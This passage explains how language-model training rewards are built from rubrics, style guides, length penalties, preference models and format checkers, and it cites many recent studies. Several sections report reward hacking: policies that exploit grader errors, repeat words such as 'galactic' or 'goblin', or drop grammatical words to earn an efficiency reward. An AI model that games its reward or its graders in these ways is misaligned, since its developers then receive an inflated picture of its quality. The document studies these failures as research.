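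### Language models as authors

Rubrics written by experts are expensive, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical responses. The first is only "Give 150 mEq over four hours." The second applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq.

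| Criterion | Weight | "Give 150" | Worked answer, 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | +5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | +4 | No | No |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | +3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | +3 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | +2 | No | No |
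| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 4/22 = 0.18 | 7/22 = 0.32 |

The second response recommends five times the safe dose and still scores higher, because in a weighted sum, points for good working can outweigh the points lost for a dangerous conclusion.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of rubric reward. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a rating given without a rubric. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

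In the best version, the judge therefore determines how much a dangerous dose matters, without using the formula. This could prevent the result in the table, but the developer can no longer see how the criteria produced the score.

In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rewards below are single ratings.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
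|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat rating against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. The larger gain came from turning the reference answer into a rubric. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded responses both during training and on the HealthBench test, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from learning what that judge scores highly. This problem mostly doesn't affect the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have known answers.

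In a further test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about mistakes left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Confusing wording may also have contributed. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response meets the −1 criterion by making the mistake, but a chemistry rubric in the same collection has a −1 criterion that says the answer "must not" make a particular assumption. Read literally, that criterion would penalise responses that avoid the assumption.

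Rubrics can also help when there is a known answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a comparison of final answers would miss. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyse wrong solutions and list about 250 typical errors for each subject. Their grader accepts a solution only if none of the listed errors applies, so a solution whose only errors are missing from the list still earns full reward. A policy trained with this grader performed almost as well as one trained by checking answers, while using less than 20% as many known answers.

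### Fixing the criteria before any response exists

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the criteria from the prompt alone, before training starts. They then score every response to a prompt against the same criteria, whereas DeepSeek's generative grader can write new principles each time it runs. People can also review the criteria before the policy learns from them.

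GPT-5 writes the rubric, and another model turns explicit constraints, such as a word limit, into small checking programs. During training, a grader marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the response a separate overall score out of 10 without using the rubric. The overall score is meant to cover what the list misses, such as whether the parts of the response fit together. With all scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is:

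reward = (rubric score + share of constraints met + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

If α is 1, a response that scores 0.8 on the rubric, meets one of two constraints and scores 0.6 overall gets a reward of (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.63. For prompts without constraints, the reward is the average of the rubric and overall scores.

Weng and colleagues tested the parts separately. The first column of results shows how well each reward ranked stored responses. The other two columns show how well a 7-billion-parameter model followed instructions and wrote after training with that reward.

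| Reward | Ranking (RewardBench v2) | Instructions (IFEval) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and constraints | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The overall score ranked stored responses better than the rubric did, but the rubric was much better for training on writing. Adding the overall score to the rubric improved ranking by 7.7 points, but improved the two training results by only 1.0 and 0.5. These results support using an overall score to fill gaps in the rubric much more strongly for ranking than for training.

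The full reward also raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points for the four models Weng and colleagues trained. When an open-weight model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the full reward's ranking score fell only from 85.1 to 84.5. The team did not repeat the training with the open-weight model's rubrics.

### Missing and overlapping criteria

A rubric may separate bad responses from decent ones but miss what makes a response excellent. This matters more as the policy improves, because more of its responses meet every criterion. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompts. GPT-4.1 also compared the policy's responses with another model's. After about 60 training steps, the policy began to lose more of these comparisons even though its reward kept rising.

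Zhang and colleagues then refined the rubrics. They scored a varied pool of responses from strong models, showed GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring ones, and asked it to turn the differences between them into criteria. They repeated this several times for each prompt. With the refined rubrics, the decline didn't start until about step 160, and the policy won 34.4% of comparisons instead of 21.7%. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

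The refined rubrics were still poor at distinguishing between good responses. Scoring with them identified the better of two good responses 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

Ties are common because yes-or-no verdicts allow only a limited number of scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict with the grader's probability that the response meets the criterion minus its probability that it doesn't. If the grader is 95% sure that one response meets the criterion and 70% sure that another does, the responses score 0.9 and 0.4 instead of both scoring 1. The policy can learn from this difference, although it reflects the grader's confidence and not necessarily the quality of the responses.

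Overlapping criteria count the same thing twice, so a topic's real weight depends on how many criteria mention it. In the bicarbonate rubric, applying the formula and showing the steps are separate criteria, so a response can earn 8 of the 22 points largely for a single calculation. A response that doesn't mention the danger of correcting too fast may miss the 4 points for explaining the partial dose and lose another point for omitting that risk.

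Akyürek and colleagues told their experts not to repeat criteria, so that a response wouldn't lose points twice for one mistake. Jiang and colleagues train a model to write rubrics, and reduce its reward when a rubric is needlessly long or repetitive.

### Rubrics that mislead the grader

A bad rubric can make a grader less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave two graders pairs of responses in which the worse response had the more appealing style. The graders' base models wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. The table shows how often each grader chose the better response.

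| Rubric | Grader based on Qwen3-8B | Grader based on Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Rated good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Rated poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better response from the worse one, so some difference between the last two rows was inevitable. The results still show that graders follow a rubric even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

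Kawabata and Sugawara first sort rubrics by whether they move a grader towards or away from the response that people preferred. They then use the sorted rubrics to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to grade responses. The grader decides whether a rubric is helpful before using it, and if it finds the rubric misleading, it judges the responses without one.

This raised the Qwen grader's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%, about what the original grader achieved with rubrics from a model four times as large. The Tulu grader improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, but it reached 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics. The drawback is that when the grader rejects a rubric, there is no written record of what it rewards.

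### Training graders to follow rubrics

A grader can also misapply a good rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader for answers to questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, the grader extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the right one. The grader isn't given the right value, so it can't copy it by mistake. For other criteria, the grader compares the response with a reference text.

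The grader was trained on verdicts from several stronger models. Judged against those models, it handled 71.7% of criteria correctly before training and 95.0% afterwards. Part of the improvement came from choosing the right method, since the untrained grader had used the wrong one for 18% of criteria. On criteria that needed judgement, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 93.1%.

Yu and colleagues also wrote responses designed to fool the grader. When a response discussed the question but never gave a final answer, the trained grader wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, or 15.7% when the grader could see the right answers and the image. For deliberately deceptive responses, the rates were 18.0% without that information and 22.4% with it. A policy can learn to exploit these errors, so they matter more than one would expect from the 95.0% figure.

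The reward is also 0 for any response that fails a criterion labeled essential, however well it does on the rest. In the bicarbonate example, the response with the dangerous dose would get 0. The short, safe response would get 0 too, because it doesn't apply the formula, which that rubric also labels essential. The method works only if the rubric's author reserves the label for criteria that every acceptable response must meet.

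Policies trained with the full system averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 image benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer.

### How accurate the grader has to be

The obvious way to choose a grader is to test how often it agrees with a stronger judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026, examined whether that agreement predicts how good the trained policy will be. The paper tested 52 language models as graders and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models on HealthBench, and some of them on PRBench. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges, both to measure the graders' agreement and to score the trained policies.

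The table shows some of the results on HealthBench's hard tasks. Agreement is an F1 score for identifying the criteria that the reference judges mark as met.

| Grader used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
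| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Agreement with the reference judges helped to identify very weak graders but did not reliably rank the rest. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the judges equally well, yet one produced a policy among the best and the other damaged the policy, a failure the researchers could not explain. LFM2 24B, the grader with the lowest agreement, still improved the largest policy but ruined the smallest, whose responses shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

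One reason may be that agreement counts every verdict equally, while the reward depends on the weights and on differences within a group. If a grader wrongly rejects the same criterion for all eight responses to a prompt, its agreement falls, but the advantages stay the same because every response loses the same amount. An error on only one response does change the advantages, and therefore what the policy learns.

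Cheap graders often did well. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across the medical, legal and financial tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader tested. An even cheaper selection rule saved 99.7% of the grading cost, but policies trained using it were 2.7 points behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the mixed set of HealthBench tasks.

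The researchers identified which cheap graders were good value only after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task couldn't be sure of picking one. They also didn't train any policy with the three reference judges, so it's unknown whether the most expensive graders would have done better. All the policies were Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. There were no controlled repeats, so small differences between graders could be due to chance. The agreement scores for HealthBench come from only 20 hard tasks, or 40 tasks in the mixed set.

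The reference judges can also make mistakes. They agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria. Two human experts found no errors in Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, but they checked only 50. If the reference judges share a weakness with the graders, a policy that exploits it would look better than it is.

On PRBench, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 whichever grader the researchers used. By the end of training, the 5,000-token limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. The study can't show whether the extra text was useful. A rubric of mostly positive criteria encourages long responses in any case, because each additional statement might meet another criterion.

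## Scoring style, length and tone

Two answers can state the same facts, one in a warm, chatty style and the other in a brisk, formal one, and neither is wrong. Because style has no single correct answer to score against, the developer has to decide how the model should write, usually in a style guide, and then turn the guide into questions that a grader can answer about a response.

### From a style guide to a score

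In its guide, Microsoft AI asks for warmth without flattery, text that is easy to scan, and a tone that suits the situation instead of copying the user's. Here are some of the guide's rules.

| Aspect | What the guide asks for |
|---|---|
| Emojis | Very few, only in clearly casual contexts, and never as list headers or a sign-off |
| Tables and Markdown | Bullets and tables for multiple points, examples or data; headings only if the answer needs distinct parts |
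| Tone | Professional by default, playful only if the user asks |
| Layout | Little preamble or wrap-up, with the important information first |
| Density | Short sentences, space between paragraphs, and no walls of text |

A program could check a few of these rules, but most need judgement. Prompted language models grade each response on particular aspects of style, giving 2 for no issues, 1 for minor issues and 0 for major ones. Microsoft AI found that this coarse scale worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, though it gives no figures. It thinks a coarse scale lets the judge interpret the rules sensibly for each prompt and so makes the judge harder to exploit. For medical answers, however, Gunjal and colleagues found that prompt-specific rubrics beat a generic one. The results may differ because good style varies much less from question to question than the facts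 an answer needs.

He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVChat*, used a stricter test for a model that talks with people over video. The model writes replies that should sound natural when read aloud. The test has seven criteria, based on six rules in the model's instructions and a requirement for proper grammar:

- talk like a friend, without preaching, and with "a touch of sharp, incisive humor"
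- answer questions about feelings or preferences naturally, and keep role-play separate from fact
- make the point in one to three sentences by default
- avoid lists, tables, emojis and anything else that doesn't suit speech
- explain the idea behind complex code or formulas
- use standard punctuation
- use proper grammar

The style reward is 1 if a language model judges that the reply meets all seven criteria, and 0 otherwise. A reply that fails one criterion therefore gets the same reward as one that fails all seven.

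The two guides differ on humour. Microsoft AI's guide reserves playfulness for users who ask for it, while the first criterion in *OmniVChat* calls for some wit by default. A grader built for one product could therefore penalise what the other product's developers want.

He et al. trained the model Qwen3-Omni with rewards for correctness, format, efficiency and style, weighted 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The efficiency reward divides each reply's correctness score by its length, then rescales the results so that the highest in the group becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. In a group of four equally correct replies, the shortest therefore earns 0.1 more than the longest after weighting, however small the difference in length.

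| Rewards used | Correctness, generated videos | Correctness, real recordings | Correctness points per 1,000 words | Replies that pass the style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.465 | 0.402 | 5.75 | 71.0% |
| All four | 0.652 | 0.632 | 18.38 | 99.2% |
| All except style | 0.661 | 0.632 | 13.70 | 78.8% |
| All except efficiency | 0.697 | 0.691 | 7.12 | 98.7% |

The style reward had a large effect on style and barely reduced correctness. But the same model applied the same criteria in training and in the test, so the 99.2% result shows only that the policy learned to satisfy this grader. It doesn't measure whether people liked the replies.

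The efficiency reward reduced correctness more, even though its weight was a fifth as large. With all four rewards, the average reply in training shrank from about 92 words to 37. Without the efficiency reward, replies were roughly 100 words long, judging by the test results. The style grader passed nearly all the replies in both cases, so asking for "one to three sentences by default" did little to control length.

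He and colleagues added the grammar criterion because, in an early trial with the same efficiency weight, another model had learned to leave out small grammatical words while keeping the facts that earned correctness points.

### Penalising length

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, because a program only has to count tokens. Deciding how long a response should be is harder, and Microsoft AI has different rules for different tasks.

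On problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = 0.25 × pass rate × (length / maximum length)

The pass rate is the share of the policy's responses to that problem that are correct. Length includes the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The table compares an easy problem with a hard one, using the highest and lowest pass rates Microsoft AI allows in training and a maximum length of 64,000 tokens.

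| Problem | Pass rate | Penalty for 16,000 tokens | Penalty for 48,000 tokens | Cost of the extra 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.006 | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.019 | 0.0125 |

The same extra reasoning is penalized eight times as much on the easy problem. The aim is to remove repetition and hedging on problems where the policy already does well, while leaving room for long reasoning on problems where it often fails. As the policy gets better at a problem, its pass rate rises and so does the penalty. The penalty can't exceed 0.2 at these pass rates, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one.

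The upper limit on pass rates matters here too, because if every response to a problem were correct, dividing by the spread would magnify small differences in length, as it did with the layout bonus in the maths example.

The penalty also weakens as Microsoft AI raises the maximum length during training. A 16,000-token response to the easy problem loses 0.20 when the maximum is 16,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when it is 64,000. At the final maximum of 128,000 tokens, there is no length penalty.

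With this formula, the shorter of two correct responses to a problem always gets a higher reward. That is reasonable when a test or a reference answer can be used to reject a response that is too short to be right. Advice and conversation have no such check, so a policy could get a higher reward by answering every question in a few words.

For open-ended prompts, Microsoft AI sets a normal range of lengths for each prompt in advance and penalises only responses outside it. If the range were 100 to 300 words, responses of 15 or 900 words would be penalised, but responses of 120 or 280 words would not. The rule is mainly there to counteract language models that grade with rubrics, which tend to push responses to become longer and more heavily formatted. It doesn't teach the policy to be concise, since cutting a response from 280 words to 120 wouldn't improve its score under this rule. If the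 responses used to set the range were padded, other padded responses could also avoid the penalty.

### Learning what readers like

Style guides are less useful for fiction, where much of what makes a story good is hard to write down. Several research groups have instead trained reward models on people's judgements, but they chose very different people to judge the stories.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used expert writers' edits of AI-generated paragraphs and treated each edited version as better than the original. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 4,000 choices by professional screenwriters and added pairs that several language models agreed on.

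In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built about 100,000 pairs of stories, but only about 6,000 pairs compare human-written stories by how many people read them. For about 40,000 others, they assumed that a story written by a person, or guided by a person's text, was better than a language model's version. A language model chose the better story in the rest.

| Reward model | Main source of judgements | Accuracy on held-out judgements | Best general language model | Guessing |
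|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | Reddit voters | 78% | 73% | 50% |
| *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | Expert editors | 74% | Close to guessing | 50% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters and language models | 68.3% | 62.0% | 50% |
| *StoryAlign* | Readership, human-written stories and language models | 75.0% | 66.3% | 25% |

The accuracies come from different tests, so they don't show which reward model is best. In *StoryAlign*, the model had to pick one story out of four, while the other tests used pairs. The labels in *StoryAlign*'s test also came mostly from votes by four language models, and people then checked the labels.

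A story's votes reflect its age and length as well as its quality. Fein and colleagues paired stories only if the one with more votes had also been posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story still had more votes in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this length balancing reached only 70% accuracy and strongly preferred longer stories. Without the rule about posting dates, accuracy levelled off at 65%.

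The models did less well when new readers judged new text. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed people the stories that their reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%, a small gap between the best and worst of 64 stories. Nine experienced writers agreed with Chakrabarty and colleagues' model 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

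A reward model that has learned one group's taste may not predict another's. When Xia and colleagues tested the model trained on expert edits, it picked the right story only 24.0% of the time, no better than guessing. The two reward models measure different things, though both are meant to measure good writing. The model trained on expert edits had learned from changes to paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which may contain little information about plot or character in a whole story.

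### What happens when a policy trains on these scores

Li and colleagues used their reward model for reinforcement learning on a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of fiction. People preferred its stories to those it wrote before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the earlier ones in 17.5%, with ties in the rest. They also preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 59.1% to 25.4%. The reward model writes an analysis before choosing between stories. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which was right on only 54.1% of the screenwriters' pairs, the stories were worse. But in *LitBench*, writing out reasoning reduced a similar grader's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

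Longer training can reverse the benefit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model on the *LitBench* reward for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of responses whose reasoning mentioned the Reddit forum also rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reasoning was never part of the reward model's input.

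Baldo and colleagues address this by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour and can write a new penalty for one of them. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalty that applies. With this method, the final benchmark score was 60.5.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair a reward model directly, in this case one trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. The policy trained on it had started opening about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs in which replies with this and other bad habits were marked as worse. A new policy trained on the retrained model still exploited it, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences was about 78.5% both before and after retraining,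 so measuring accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Written criteria can have similar effects. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to score stories on 16 aspects of writing. Six aspects, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, add points, and ten, such as clichés and weak dialogue, subtract them. Models trained towards the positive aspects started writing purple prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language.

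Shorter stories also scored too well, because they gave the judge fewer sentences to criticise. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, so a story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward. Readers who didn't know which model had written each story preferred the trained 9-billion-parameter model to its starting version, and rated it about level with a model three times its size. Each training group also included a story by a human author, so the scoring criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

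### OpenAI's goblins

A style reward can also change responses it was not meant to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began frequently mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both in the search. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

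The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 80 times as often per response as elsewhere.

One of the training rewards encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to responses that contained either word. OpenAI has not published how much higher the scores were, or whether the grader was a trained reward model or a prompted one.

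OpenAI wanted to reward playful language, but it unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins. Creature metaphors are a sign of playfulness, and the grader gave higher scores to answers that used them. The policy could add one to almost any answer. A style reward can reinforce any feature that marks the style in the responses it scores, as the *LitBench* reward did with the word "galactic".

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions, though from a much lower level. The same policy writes both kinds of response, so what it learns from one can affect the other.

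OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some responses written during reinforcement learning become examples that a model later learns to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it isn't clear how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused examples.

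In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

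## Scoring format

Format covers the properties of a response that an ordinary program can check without interpreting the content. Examples are whether the answer is inside the required tags, whether the output is valid JSON (a standard notation for structured data), and its word count, headings and language. Format is therefore easy to score, but the score means little on its own. For example, a JSON checker will accept a booking for 31 February if the syntax is valid.

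Developers reward format because a verifier has to find an answer before comparing it with the reference, and because users ask for specific formats, such as a word limit or output that another program can read.

### DeepSeek-R1's tags

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For maths problems, the final answer also had to be in a set form, such as a box. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

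reward = accuracy reward + format reward

DeepSeek gave the model a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek made no other demands on the reasoning because it wanted to see what the model would learn by itself.

If the format and accuracy rewards are each worth 1, a wrong answer with the right tags earns 1, so the policy can learn the tags even from problems it can't solve. Once every response in a group has the tags, the format reward cancels out and only accuracy affects training.

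Later systems kept different parts of this design. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained models to solve maths problems in several languages and kept the equal weights. To earn their format reward, a response must also contain at least 100 characters of reasoning, which stops the policy from answering almost immediately. When they removed the format reward, the policy often skipped reasoning, repeated itself or added irrelevant text, especially with the smallest model and in languages such as Thai and Swahili. But 100 characters is only about a sentence, and the checker can't detect whether that sentence is reasoning.

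Microsoft AI began its maths and science training with the same prompt template, but its reward formula has no separate term for tags. The company later converted successful responses from this training to its own chat format and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate them. This copy learned the new format from the examples, without needing a reward for it.

### From a request to a checker

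Suppose a user asks for "one paragraph, fewer than 50 words". A developer can turn this into two checks:

- Split the response at blank lines and count the pieces that contain text. There must be exactly one.
- Split the response at spaces and count the words. There must be at most 49.

Even these rules involve choices about how to count paragraphs and words. If blank lines separate paragraphs, a list of seven items with no blank lines passes as one paragraph, but a response that starts with "Here is your summary:" and a blank line counts as two and fails the first check. "Well-known" counts as one word and "well known" as two.

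IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, covers 25 types of constraint and checks each with a short program. It reports two scores. The strict score checks the response as written, while the loose score also accepts a response that passes once its first or last line or some font markings are removed. A developer who uses such checks as a reward has to choose between the two, because only the strict version teaches the policy to leave out an introductory line.

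Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with checkers of this kind in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They attached up to six constraints to ordinary requests, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory constraints in the same prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of the results for each constraint. With equal weights, a single paragraph of 60 words would get half the reward for the request above.

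### Constraints the policy has not practised

A policy could do well on IFEval by learning its 25 templates without getting better at following instructions in general. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although many far smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval.

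They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, on IFEval's templates and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

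The training clearly carried over to new constraints, though unevenly, and the model still failed more than half of IFBench. The same team wrote both the 29 new training constraints and the 58 test constraints, using a single classification of constraint types. The benefit might be smaller on constraints that someone else wrote.

Some of what the policy learned was specific to the numbers in its training prompts. It did worse when the training and test limits came from non-overlapping ranges, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing, than when the ranges were the same. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself. Training with up to five or six constraints at once also helped, even though the test prompts had at most three.

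Training with the checkers lowered the general chat score. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A usable recipe is hard to write under that rule, and many models prioritized the recipe. Models trained with the checkers tended to prioritize the rule, because the reward didn't depend on the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward model to restore the balance.

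*VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check the constraints they can and a language model to judge the rest. Its training data covers five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Training also improved performance on most of the IFEval constraint types outside those five. The table shows the effect of removing either kind of grader.

| Graders used in training | IFEval | CFBench (a broader set of constraints) |
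|---|---|---|
| Programs and language model | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Language model only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Programs can check every constraint in IFEval, yet removing the language model lowered the IFEval score slightly more than removing the programs did. Training on constraints that need judgement therefore seems to help with those that programs can check.

### Rewarding a single language

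R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning more readable.

Microsoft AI had a different motive. As it allowed longer responses, foreign words began to appear in the model's reasoning. Their appearance coincided with growing mismatches between the probabilities computed by the system that writes responses and the one that trains on them, and these mismatches made training unstable. Microsoft AI therefore rewards reasoning in English, the main language of its training data:

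language reward = max(1 − 0.005 × number of non-English words, 0)

With 40 non-English words, the language reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Microsoft AI gives it a weight of 0.5, so it adds 0.4 to the total, compared with 0.5 for reasoning entirely in English. The table compares the two formulas, with English as the target language.

| Reasoning | DeepSeek's reward | Microsoft AI's reward | Microsoft AI's reward after weighting |
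|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words, 40 not English | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 words, 40 not English | 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 words, 400 not English | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek's formula hardly penalises a few foreign words in a long response, while Microsoft AI's deducts the same amount for them whatever the length. This suits the Microsoft AI formula's purpose, since even a few unlikely words can cause a mismatch. But its reward reaches 0 at 200 non-English words, so the policy has no incentive to avoid further ones. The formula also makes no exception for tasks such as translation, where the reasoning may need foreign words. Microsoft AI found that preventing the model from choosing very unlikely tokens was about as effective as this reward against isolated foreign words.

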